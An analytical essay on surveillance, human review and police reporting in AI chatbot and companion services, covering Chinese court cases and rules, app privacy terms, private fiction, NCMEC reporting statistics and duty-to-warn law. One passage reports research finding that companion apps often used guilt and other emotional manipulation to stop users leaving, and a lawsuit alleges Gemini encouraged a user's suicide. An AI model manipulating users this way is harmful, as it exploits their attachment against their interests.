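The appeal court held hearings in January and May 2026 and gave its final judgment on 3 December. It upheld both sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene materials for profit, according to 刘 (2026), *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, in the Beijing News. 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) quotes Zhou calling the change a slight adjustment, but it may matter more for other companion apps, because the first court had found no dissemination in private chats. Neither report gives the appeal court's reasons. Police, prosecutors and judges had disagreed about the right charge throughout the case.

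Another Chinese court, in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, has since followed the first court's approach. It gave six people sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months for a service that generated sexual chats and images. The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users acted within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. In 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), Zhu Zhanglin, the judge in charge of the case, said sentencing should distinguish closed interactions from public distribution. On this view, people who run a private service can still be convicted, though they may receive a lighter sentence.

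These cases also put pressure on companies to monitor private chats, because a Chinese provider that doesn't takes a legal risk. AlienChat's developers reviewed the background descriptions of characters, but the Xuhui court faulted them for not checking what users and the model then wrote. Since the arrests, developers have lengthened their lists of sensitive words, upgraded their filters and invited users to test them, according to the South China Morning Post.

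### China's rules of July 2026

AlienChat's offence was sexual content, but the rules that took effect in China on 15 July 2026 are about users' attachment to companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued them in April. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that they ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". Providers must also warn users against relying too much on companions, and may not make replacing social interaction a goal of the service.

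Some of the largest companies responded by withdrawing their companions. On the day the rules took effect, ByteDance dropped the feature from its chatbot Doubao and Alibaba dropped it from Qwen. Tencent also closed its companion service, according to the Associated Press report *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026). The choice is understandable, because a filter can check a reply for sexual words, but emotional dependence develops over months of harmless messages. To detect it, a company would probably have to track each user's behaviour over time. Removing the feature avoids that surveillance, but it also ends every relationship users had with their companions, including those that did no harm.

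Qwen's companions disappeared at once. Doubao gave users three months to transfer theirs to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, and scheduled the rest for deletion on 15 October. Because the two apps' servers aren't connected, users doubted that the transferred characters would be the ones they knew. Fu describes Maoxiang as an app for building personalised characters and stories. Users could therefore keep a companion despite the rules by moving it to an app for fiction, and might go on talking to it in the same way.

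Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and told Fu that she cried for days. Other users uninstalled the apps in protest or urged people to phone the authorities and the companies. Some suspected that the government wanted women to give up virtual partners and have children, but the report gives no evidence for this.

One user's story shows both why regulators worried and why losing a companion hurt. A woman surnamed Chen had modelled a Doubao companion on her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. Sixth Tone reports that her chatting became an addiction and made her cling to the past, which is close to the dependence the rules were meant to prevent. She was still attached to the character after the shutdown. She joined a group defending users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid another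 platform to recreate him. She said she would gladly pay to have the original back.

Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who researches AI companionship, prefers better platform regulation to outright bans. She wants companies to let users save their memories, move their characters and mourn. The Replika experiment gives her proposal some support, because participants expected to mourn less if they could get the original companion back.

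### What companion apps' terms let staff read

Users who move to another companion app take an intimate history with them, and the new company may have broad rights over it. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic AI platforms, three Western (Replika, Nomi and Grok's companion Ani) and three Chinese (Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao).

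All three Western platforms reserve the right to let authorised staff access or review what users write, for safety and other purposes. Grok's policy, for example, allows review to investigate misuse and to improve product features. Staff may therefore read what a user writes even if none of it is prohibited. Luka told the Garante in 2023 that it strictly limited employees' access to personal data, but also that it used human reviewers when evaluating its model and developing its filters.

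The terms also give companies considerable freedom to reuse chats. Replika's require a "perpetual, irrevocable, and sublicensable" licence to users' content. Nomi's allow the company to use users' content in a financing or sale of the service, so a buyer can acquire their intimate conversations. Only Grok, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao let users opt out of having their chats used for training. Maoxiang, where Doubao sent its users, lists marketing among its purposes for handling data.

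None of the six platforms gives detailed criteria for when it shares data with third parties or how often those parties have access. The analysis covers only written policies, so it doesn't establish how often staff use their right to read chats. Users can't tell either, but they have to agree to the widest access the terms allow.

### Whether restriction moves users somewhere worse

Critics of restriction often argue that it drives people to services with fewer safeguards. The most direct evidence comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay platforms and interviewed four people who had built one. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, was open about recruiting people who were leaving Character.AI. "You'd be stupid not to, right?" he said. He said his core users were "16 to 25, give or take".

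Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. Users began arriving from Character.AI's communities almost immediately. He let them connect their own models, including open-source ones that had no safety restrictions and would "pretty much say anything". He said that most of the chats were romantic or sexual roleplay and that the users were on the young side, though he collected no data on their ages.

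Many of the platforms checked age only with a tickbox. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found characters built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including one looking for a "perfect suicide partner". A site like this could be much more dangerous for a teenager in distress than the one that had excluded them.

The new services could also be worse for privacy. Noé Campo built Seewa AI alone in three weeks. He could read every chat, and did, although the site told users that their conversations were encrypted and stayed between them and their companions. About a third of the photos users had uploaded were tagged "intimate". Luong had read many chat logs on OpenCharacter too. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs the roleplay app AICHIKI from Romania, reviews flagged content with his wife.

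Even a service this small can use automated scanning. Campo said his moderation tool had flagged one conversation out of thousands as possible child sexual abuse material. The Bureau did not verify the exchange. A large service might have a second reviewer check such a flag, but on Seewa one developer wrote the privacy promise, read the chats and received the flag, so a user had nobody else there to appeal to.

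This reporting shows that some people moved to other apps and that some of the apps available to them were carelessly run, but it doesn't show how many people moved. Seewa had fewer than 400 users, and OpenCharacter, by Luong's count, had about 100,000. De Freitas and colleagues reported in 2024 that Character.AI had 28 million active users, so even if every OpenCharacter user had come from there, they would be less than 0.5% of that number. The Bureau also doesn't say when OpenCharacter grew, and some of the app's users may have come for reasons unrelated to the age ban, such as dislike of the filters. Developers also have an interest in making their apps sound popular.

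An analysis of 110 companion sites, cited by the Bureau, estimated that people in the UK visit them between 46 million and 91 million times a month. That is a lot of demand, but one person can make many visits, and the total doesn't show what visitors used before or whether a restriction sent them there. People who run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers are even harder to count because no provider sees their chats. So are teenagers who stopped using companion apps after Character.AI's ban, since they had no reason to ask for alternatives on Reddit.

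Even a reliable count of the users who moved wouldn't show whether restriction did more harm than good. Suppose one in five excluded users moves to another service and the rest stop. If the movers are typical, total harm increases only if the new service is more than five times as harmful per user as the old one. But the movers may not be typical, because the most dependent users have the strongest reason to look for a replacement and may also be the most at risk. The calculation also ignores any benefit lost by the users who stopped, such as company when they were lonely.

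The large services in this comparison had risks of their own. The Bureau cites research by De Freitas on 1,200 goodbyes in the six most-downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI and Chai. Of the replies, 37.4% used some form of emotional manipulation, such as guilt, to keep the user from leaving. A user who moves from one of these apps to a small one may lose a working filter and a professional moderation team while facing the same pressure to stay.

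To measure the effect of a restriction properly, researchers would have to follow the same people across services before and after it, and record both harms and benefits. They would also need to study different kinds of restriction separately, because an excluded teenager or a user whose companion is deleted has a reason to look elsewhere for everything the service provided, while an adult who loses one type of scene has a reason to look elsewhere only for that scene.

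## The case for leaving private fiction unwatched

Some people think providers shouldn't monitor private fiction at all. They may accept limits on what a company's model writes, but they object to the company scanning stories for clues about the author and to its staff reading them. AI Dungeon players, civil liberties groups and scholars of privacy law have each made part of this argument.

The argument has two premises. The people in a story are invented, so nothing that happens to them harms anyone. Writing a story is a way of thinking, and people think less freely when somebody may be watching. The conclusion is that a private story written with a model deserves at least as much protection as one written in a notebook.

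### Invented people

A character murdered in an unpublished thriller feels no pain and has no real family to grieve. A published story might upset or influence its readers, but a private one has no reader except its author.

This reasoning covers only invented people. If a user uploads a photograph of real child abuse and asks the model to build a scene around it, the photograph records a crime against a real child, whatever the user calls the text. Supporters of private fiction can concede this without weakening their case much, because a company can match files against known abuse images without reading anyone's prose.

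A sexual story about a named classmate is a harder case to defend. A supporter might reply that a story nobody shares can't humiliate the classmate, and that the wrong lies in sharing it. That works for a story only its writer can read, but a provider may hold a copy, and the AI Dungeon excerpts that a contractor leaked in 2021 may have contained real names. The danger to the classmate grows with the number of people who can open the file, so human review could add to it.

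### Drafting as a way of thinking

In *The state can read your mind*, the psychologist McCarthy-Jones argues that people think in notebooks, unsent emails and conversations with AI as well as in their heads, and that "the expression can be the thinking." A novelist may not know what her narrator will do until she has written it. The AI Dungeon player Mimi told Wired that the game "allowed me to explore aspects of my psyche that I never realized existed."

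The law treats freedom of thought as absolute, and McCarthy-Jones would extend that protection to writing that is "genuinely exploratory and unfinished." But someone working out how to attack a school also writes exploratory, unfinished notes. An outsider would usually have to read a text to tell the difference, which is what the rule is supposed to prevent. Supporters could make the rule workable by presuming that every private draft is thinking until police have separate evidence of a crime, but the protection would then no longer be absolute.

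### Thinking while watched

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, calls the freedom at stake "intellectual privacy", meaning protection from surveillance and interference while people make up their minds. In *The Dangers of Surveillance*, Richards (2013) makes the moral claim that free citizens should be able to develop their own ideas, including trivial and eccentric ones, and the empirical claim that surveillance "inclines us to the mainstream and the boring." In an interview with Selinger, *What is intellectual privacy, and how yours is being violated*, he said that intellectual privacy covers desires and fantasies as well as beliefs.

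The worry for fiction is that a novelist who suspects a stranger may read her chapter will make her arsonist less convincing, and the book will be worse even though no one censored her.

Richards draws his evidence from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison with a central watchtower, from Orwell, and from research on surveillance in communist and democratic states. Most of this evidence concerns governments, so researchers would have to measure separately how much a company's classifier inhibits a novelist. Richards does give a reason to worry about companies too, since governments buy or subpoena the data that companies collect.

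Users of companion apps also fear being seen, though often by people they know. In the interview study *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), eleven participants worried about others seeing their conversations, especially friends, family or colleagues. One said they would feel "really ashamed" if the sexual conversations became public. This is mainly a fear of leaks, so better security might relieve much of it even if automated scanning continued.

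Richards quotes an opposing view from the American judge Richard Posner, who was defending government data collection. Posner argued that a computer can't invade privacy by sifting through data, because it is not sentient, and that this sifting keeps people from reading most private data. If he is right, a novelist whose chapters never trigger a flag has lost no privacy.

A writer doesn't know in advance which chapter will lead a classifier to call in a human reader. Bentham designed a prison where inmates would behave because they couldn't tell when the warden was looking, and the classifier might have a similar effect. Richards also objects to the power that surveillance gives the watcher to blackmail, discriminate or enforce rules selectively. A stored flag can give a company some of that power before anyone has read the story. Posner's argument works much better for an output filter that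 keeps no record, because the filter replaces a passage without collecting anything about the writer.

*Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a reply to Richards's article by other privacy scholars, shares his concern but calls intellectual privacy "too narrow and politically fraught" as a basis for policy. It proposes limits on broad, indiscriminate surveillance instead. This would be more practical for private sessions, because nobody would have to decide whether a romantic chat with an AI companion counts as intellectual activity before protecting it.

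### The notebook comparison

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, compares the intimate detail in chat logs to that in "a handwritten diary". It argues that police need a warrant to obtain the logs, which means showing a judge probable cause and describing what they want to search. A notebook has roughly this protection. Police can obtain it once they have a reason, but nobody reads everyone's notebooks to look for grounds for suspicion.

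Unlike a notebook, though, a model writes some of the text. Utah Business reported that most of AI Dungeon's pornographic text came from the AI, even if players prompted it. A provider may therefore have a part in composing a scene that a paper seller would not, and it can reasonably refuse to produce one. Supporters of leaving private fiction unwatched can accept such refusals and still oppose monitoring, since sentences the model wrote are weak evidence about the user.

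The provider has to process the text to supply the service. Richards draws on the history of libraries to address this. Librarians needed to know something about their patrons' reading to help them, and they concluded that they owed those patrons confidentiality. They successfully lobbied for state laws to protect library records. By the same reasoning, a provider's unavoidable access to a story would be a reason to restrict what it does with the story.

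Chatbot users have no such protection now. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, writes that chatbots "feel private but are not governed by anything resembling professional secrecy." The notebook comparison is therefore an argument for changing the rules, and users who assume the rules already work that way can get into trouble.

Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes a Florida woman who apparently treated Claude like a diary. According to an arrest report, Claude's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, which led to human review and then to police involvement. Anthropic has not confirmed the case. She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026). If she had used a paper diary, probably no one would have known. Whether that would have been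 better depends on whether she meant the threats, which a charge doesn't establish.

### A plan presented as a story

Someone who intends to attack a school could ask a model for help with a "novel" about it. The argument that fiction involves only invented people would fail here, because the writer would be using the story to prepare an attack on real people. This objection became urgent after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026, which killed eight people. OpenAI had concluded that the shooter's activity on ChatGPT didn't meet its threshold for telling police.

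The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) opposes making companies liable for failing to report what users write privately, arguing in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that this would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch people more closely. Companies that face penalties for missing a killer but none for reporting a novelist will report more novelists. The Canadian civil liberties group JCCF (2026) warns that the proposals made after the shooting could bring private AI conversations under state surveillance.

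The New York Times' *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) describes a proposal that chatbot companies report suspicious activity, as banks do. Zadig, Yahoo's security chief, objected that companies compelled to do police work might become government agents, which could make their investigations unconstitutional searches. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned that more reports might overwhelm police. Neither objection rules out voluntary monitoring, and Zadig's was partly meant to protect the investigations companies already carry out.

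Richards is more direct about the downside. In the interview with Selinger, he brought up the government's complaint that encryption makes police work harder, and answered that civil liberties are supposed to "introduce inefficiencies." Signal, the encrypted messaging service, operates on this principle. The podcast introduction to Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026) acknowledges that there is almost certainly illegal activity on Signal that nobody, including its president, Meredith Whittaker, knows about. People who want private fiction left alone similarly have to accept that some criminal plans will go unnoticed. How much this weakens their case depends on how many of those plans a provider would have caught.

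### How a narrow ban spreads

AI Dungeon players also argued in 2021 that censorship tends to expand, a concern that doesn't depend on defending the banned material. The Discord user Wolfe objected to "the creeping nature of such censorship." Once a company has built a filter and hired reviewers, adding another category takes little extra work, and refusing to add one can look like indifference to the harm.

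Some early evidence suggested that monitoring could spread beyond its original target. Utah Business reported that players of Latitude's game found the test filter also affected stories with bestiality, although the list it quoted from Latitude covered only sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's broader filter later reached players, but Latitude also stopped reading their stories, so the spread was neither steady nor irreversible.

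It helps to distinguish content rules from monitoring, because a company can permit more fiction while continuing to monitor the people who write it. OpenAI's rules are an example. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story depicting a suicide and should flirt if an adult asks. He also wrote in the post that automated systems would monitor for serious misuse.

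The better evidence that monitoring spreads beyond its original purpose comes from what happens to stored text. EFF points out that police have sought "keyword" warrants, which demand the identity of anyone who searched for a particular phrase. In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Most belonged to users with no connection to the case, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*. Those users had no reason to expect that a newspaper's lawyers might see what they wrote. Earlier deletion might have protected them in a way that a rule about content would not.

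### Services built so that the provider can't read

Some developers try to make private text inaccessible instead of promising not to look. Ordinary encryption protects users less than they may expect. AI Dungeon encrypts stories but keeps the keys on its own servers. Someone who stole only the encrypted files couldn't read them, but the company can. It has to decrypt a story whenever the player continues it, because the model needs readable text to predict the next words.

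NovelAI grew directly out of the 2021 dispute. Its founders used GPT-Neo, an openly available model outside OpenAI's control. Utah Business reported that NovelAI's Discord server grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members within days of Latitude's announcement, before the product had reached an early test version.

NovelAI stores only encrypted copies of users' stories on its servers and leaves the key with the user. According to *Privacy and Security*, a community guide to the service, logging in creates a key on the user's device, and that key unlocks a separate key for each story. The device does all the decryption, so neither NovelAI's staff nor a hacker who copied the archive could read the stories. A review by AI Apps for Authors, *NovelAI*, names a different encryption method but describes the same basic design.

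They also agree that it has a limit, because the server has to receive the relevant part of the story in readable form when the user asks for the next passage. The guide says NovelAI doesn't log these requests. The reviewer writes that NovelAI's answer to the AI Dungeon disaster "isn't a privacy policy. It's math," but this is true only of stored stories, and users still have to take the company's word on how it handles text being processed.

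AI Dungeon considers the extra security of user-held encryption keys minimal, and notes that thousands of its players would have lost their stories for good after forgetting a username or password. Losing stories this way is a real drawback, but the company's view of the security benefit is hard to reconcile with its own history. If users had held the keys, the outsider who downloaded private stories in April 2021 would have got unreadable text.

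When a writer runs the model on their own computer, no provider is involved. Novellis' *Privacy-First AI* describes a novel-writing tool that stores manuscripts locally and can work with Ollama, a program for running language models on a personal computer. With Ollama, no text leaves the machine for analysis, so no company can scan the story, leak it or ban its author. However, the author needs a computer able to run the model, and anyone who gets hold of that computer can still read the files. The Washington Post found a dozen court cases that cited chatbot transcripts, and in many of them the transcripts came from searches of users' devices.

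A third design keeps the model in a data centre but seals it off from the people who run it. It uses a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates data during processing. The user's device encrypts the prompt, the sealed hardware decrypts it and runs the model, and the reply goes back encrypted. If the system works properly and keeps no copy, the company can't read the conversation or hand it over. Text loses this protection when it leaves the sealed hardware, such as for long-term memory, an outside tool or human safety review. The company could also weaken the design later.

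In principle, a provider could run an output filter inside the sealed hardware and still stop its model from writing certain scenes. Human review is much harder to combine with sealed hardware. Altman has promised features that keep data private "even from OpenAI employees", but with an exception that escalates the most critical risks to human reviewers. That exception requires a way to let text out, and users would have to trust OpenAI to decide when to use it.

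### A legal privilege for AI conversations

Altman has also proposed protecting conversations with AI through a legal privilege, which keeps certain communications, such as those between a client and a lawyer, out of evidence. In a June 2025 post quoted in Roth and Wexler's *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, he wrote that "talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor." By September OpenAI was lobbying policymakers for this level of protection.

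A broad privilege would stop courts from forcing users or providers to disclose chats. A novelist going through a divorce could keep her husband's lawyers from obtaining her drafts. The privilege wouldn't by itself stop the provider from scanning those drafts, training on them or closing her account. Altman's version also has exceptions for threats to life and plans to harm others, so OpenAI's reviewers could still read an arson scene in her novel if a classifier wrongly flagged it as a plan.

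Professional privilege is also a poor fit for fiction. Robbins argues in *Against an AI Privilege* that privileges protect human relationships in which the listener has an enforceable duty of secrecy, and that a chatbot has no licence to lose. Peter Swire, quoted in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, would consider a privilege only where a chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a doctor or lawyer, so a chatbot playing a ship's captain would not qualify.

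Existing privileges would not help most writers either. Roth and Wexler argue that these privileges already cover some chats that a client needs to get a lawyer's help. Courts have disagreed even about chats used for legal preparation. Dippenaar (2026) reports in *Your ChatGPT prompts could become evidence one day* that a judge in *United States v. Heppner* allowed prosecutors to use a defendant's legal queries to Claude, while a New York court in *Assini v. Hayward* refused to make OpenAI hand over a litigant's ChatGPT history.

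Robbins also points out that private diaries have no privilege. Courts can order their disclosure, though a judge may restrict who sees them. Altman's proposal would therefore give a story typed into ChatGPT more protection from courts than the same story in a notebook, but OpenAI could still examine it. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that a credible privilege might require that providers be unable, or legally forbidden, to access protected chats. OpenAI has its own interest in a privilege, which could also keep records out of lawsuits against the company.

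Robbins would prefer confidentiality laws that limit how long providers keep sensitive chats and what they use them for, with a narrow exception for disclosure under a judge's supervision. Such laws would come closer to what AI Dungeon's players wanted, because they would bind the company itself. But he is thinking of uses such as mental health self-help and support after sexual assault. The laws might cover a survivor who writes about her abuse with a chatbot, but probably not a thriller writer, unless legislators extended them to private writing in general.

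## The case for human review and reporting

Child protection bodies, victims' families, some governments and the largest AI companies want providers to sometimes intervene in private sessions. They make two arguments, which support different measures. One is that a company shouldn't produce sexual content about children, even as fiction. The other is that a company that learns of a serious danger should act on it. A company could accept only the first and refuse to write a sexual scene about a child without caring who asked for it, or accept only the second and report a user who is planning a shooting without objecting to any of the fiction that user writes.

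### Sexual fiction about children

The argument about fiction is that a company that lets its model write a sexual scene about a child has helped to create the scene, unlike a shop that sells notebooks. The company can therefore refuse without proof that the scene will hurt anyone, just as a human ghostwriter could.

Child protection bodies add that such material does harm. NCMEC's *Prevention in Generative AI Services* quotes a survivor who believes that abusive AI images, even unreal ones, "perpetuate and normalize harmful behavior and attitudes towards children." NCMEC also warns that some models have generated written instructions on how to abuse a child and avoid detection. A story could contain the same instructions, so a text can be harmful even if it is fiction. However, most of NCMEC's evidence concerns pictures, which can have direct victims in a way that a story about an invented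 child does not. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender had direct access to the child.

Banning or reporting someone for a request needs more justification than refusing it, and depends on what the request reveals about the person. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a policy proposal that NCMEC's president and two state attorneys general welcomed, calls on US states to make deliberate attempts to generate illegal material a crime, including attempts through prompts. If a company's safeguards work, the model never produces the material, and prosecutors have only the attempt to go on. The change would let police intervene earlier when someone keeps testing the safeguards. This makes sense for a man who uploads a photograph of a neighbour's daughter and asks for a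 sexual version. It is much less convincing for a novelist who asked for a chapter, and the proposal is mainly about images.

OpenAI's September 2025 policy covers fiction by prohibiting "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". It describes cases OpenAI has seen, in which some users upload abuse images as part of a fictional sexual roleplay and others try to coax the model into writing stories that put minors in sexual or abusive situations. OpenAI bans the accounts in both cases, and also reports them to NCMEC if apparent CSAM is involved. This condition suggests that OpenAI reports users who upload abuse images but not those who only ask for stories.

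Other statements on the same page are broader. OpenAI writes that it reports any user who attempts to generate CSAM or child sexual exploitation material ("CSEM"), a term the page doesn't define, and that its child safety team reports all instances of CSAM, "including uploads and requests." If a written story can count as either kind of material, asking for one could lead to a report. A writer working on a novel about abuse can't tell from the page whether she risks a ban, which would take away her account, or a report, which may give police her name.

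One objection is that software can't distinguish a survivor's memoir from a fantasy about abuse. OpenAI addresses this with human review, which it says happens only when a classifier flags potential abuse. This limit applies to its checks for child exploitation, not to the contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies for quality. In its 2026 proposal, OpenAI recommends that providers have a person review such cases before reporting them, partly to avoid burdening investigators with "automated or low-confidence reporting." A stranger will then read some innocent and very personal writing, but the alternatives are to send it to the authorities unread or to report nobody. NCMEC acknowledges that prevention is likely to win wider support than surveillance and reporting.

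### What OpenAI's reports to NCMEC count

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC have increased, but the increase may not be a reliable measure of how many dangerous people use ChatGPT. Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives the figures for early 2024, and OpenAI has published figures for the same months of 2025 and 2026.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content | Pieces per report |
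|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 | 3.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 | 1.0 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 | 1.0 |

Between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, the number of reports OpenAI made rose about 79-fold, but the number of pieces of content they covered rose only about 23-fold. The average report went from covering more than three pieces of content to about one, so OpenAI probably changed how it grouped content into reports or began to report a different mix of cases. More users, more image uploads and better detection could each have raised the totals too.

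Reports also don't correspond one-to-one with offenders. OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or one item, and that its total includes supplementary reports on especially serious cases. In its 2026 proposal, OpenAI recommends combining related files into one report per user or incident. If it does this more often, its count will fall even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

The totals don't separate stories from files, but NCMEC's data suggest that stories are a small part. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the AI-related reports it received from all companies in 2025. Over 145,000 were about people using AI tools to alter abuse files, and over 30,000 were about people who uploaded images and added text prompts. About 3,000 were about other forms of exploitation, such as grooming through chat. NCMEC has no category for written fiction, though some reports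 about it could be among the 133,000 or more that didn't explain how AI was involved.

A large number of reports can also mislead. In a 2025 article about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that 380,000 of these came from Amazon and none of those involved AI-generated material. Amazon had been comparing its training data with known abuse images, and had deliberately set the matching so loosely that it produced many false positives. The reporting form had one box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for anything from a text-only prompt to a file found in training data. Over the whole of 2025, Amazon sent 1.1 million reports that NCMEC said contained no actionable information.

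OpenAI's figures show that it reports people on a large scale, and some of those reports may have protected children. But the figures can't show how many of the people it reported were dangerous, or how many had only tried to write a story.

### The therapist's duty to protect

The argument about danger depends on what a provider knows, whatever genre the user was writing in. Its best-known legal model is a California murder case. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a woman. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at Moore's request but released him because he seemed rational. Moore's superior then told staff to take no further action to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

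Tarasoff's parents sued. Under the common law, people generally have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that the therapist-patient relationship creates an exception. A therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. Moore, the therapist, had told the police, but the court still allowed the claim because nobody had warned Tarasoff.

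The court answered two objections that critics now raise against AI companies. Psychiatrists' organisations argued that therapists can't predict violence reliably and tend to predict too much of it. The judges accepted that prediction was difficult, but called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save. They added that a warning affects a patient much less than confinement, and that a therapist who uses ordinary professional skill isn't negligent merely for judging wrongly.

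The therapists also argued that patients wouldn't speak openly without confidentiality. The court replied that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." But it also wrote that patients carry out few of the threats they express in therapy, and that therapists shouldn't routinely reveal them. Under the ruling, a therapist should disclose a confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and should do so discreetly. If the duty is extended to chatbots, these limits should apply too.

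One judge, Stanley Mosk, agreed that the parents could sue, but only because the therapists had predicted the killing. He objected to holding therapists liable for violence they had failed to foresee, because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for predicting it.

### How far a chat provider resembles a therapist

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, argues for a narrow version of this duty for AI companies. For therapists, 29 US states already require some form of warning or protection, and another 17 permit it. Lior thinks the duty might be easier to apply to a chat provider in one respect, because a therapist has to break a professional promise of secrecy to give a warning, while a company has made a much weaker promise or none. This difference exists under current law, but relying on it makes users' lack of protection a reason to expose them further. The argument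 would also no longer apply if legislators gave chats the confidentiality that Altman has called for.

The comparison is weaker for judging danger. Moore knew Poddar as a patient and could have asked him what he meant, but a provider's reviewer has only the text. Therapists also rarely hear invented murder plots, whereas a model may write thousands of them. Lior expects a substantial number of false positives because AI companies have so many users and violent language is so common online. A few unnecessary warnings from one clinic may be acceptable, but the California court wasn't considering a system that reads the writing of millions of people.

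Many chats also contain no identifiable victim, and a company may have no way to find a woman whom a user calls only "my ex". Even when the victim can be identified, California now expects a therapist to make reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police, while OpenAI's published procedure provides for telling the police and doesn't mention warning the victim.

How closely a provider resembles a therapist may depend on what the user is doing. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who wondered whether a duty to warn might be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist." That could cover a man who tells his AI companion every night how much he hates his brother, but it wouldn't naturally cover a woman who expresses the same hatred while playing a knight. *Will Your "Smart"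 Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, considers it legally plausible that courts could extend the duty to AI therapy apps, since judges created it.

The comparison is most persuasive once a reviewer has read a session and concluded that the user really means to kill someone. At that point the provider knows what Moore knew, and having learned it from a chat log is a poor excuse for doing nothing. This supports a duty like Mosk's, to act on a danger the company has recognised, more strongly than a duty to search every session for dangers. A company could try to avoid having to act by not monitoring at all, so that it never learns of a danger. Lior raises this possibility but expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance when there is clear evidence that serious harm occurs.

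Lawsuits by victims and their families often call for measures other than a police report, such as restricting an account. In a complaint that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) excerpted, a woman who alleges sustained harassment and explicit threats argues that OpenAI owed foreseeable victims reasonable care in deciding whether to "provide, restore, or continue access to ChatGPT" for dangerous users. In *Gavalas v. Google*, which Lior discusses, a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself, and that Google flagged the account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. No court has yet tested these allegations, but if they are true, the companies could have closed or limited the accounts without involving the police. Supporters of police referral reply that a ban leaves a violent person free to carry on elsewhere, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

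### The disclosure of August 2025

Many users learned that OpenAI might report them from *Helping people when they need it most*, a post OpenAI published on 26 August 2025 that was mainly about how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress. Partway through, OpenAI disclosed that when users are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers could ban accounts, and if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might refer the case to police.

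OpenAI treated suicide and self-harm differently, writing that it was not then referring these cases to police "to respect people's privacy given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions." Privacy can't be the whole explanation, because people type threats against others into the same private chats. A threat also endangers someone who had no part in the conversation and has no chance to seek help. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) note that suicide isn't a crime in most jurisdictions and that fear of forced intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts. They recommend sending such cases to crisis support or emergency services instead. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact for it to notify when the user might need support.

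In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai collected responses from critics who feared that armed police would make a mental health crisis worse, including the novelist John Darnielle, who wrote, "That'll surely help." Excluding self-harm cases from police reports answers part of this objection, but a person in a psychotic crisis may also threaten others. Human review then helps only if the reviewers recognise the crisis and can reach someone better suited to respond than an armed officer.

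Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would deal with swatting, in which a hoaxer gets police to raid an innocent person. Someone could impersonate an enemy, type threats into ChatGPT and wait for the company to call the police. OpenAI didn't respond at the time. Under its later procedure, reviewers look at an account's behaviour over time. This might expose a hoax on a long-used account but would reveal little about a new one.

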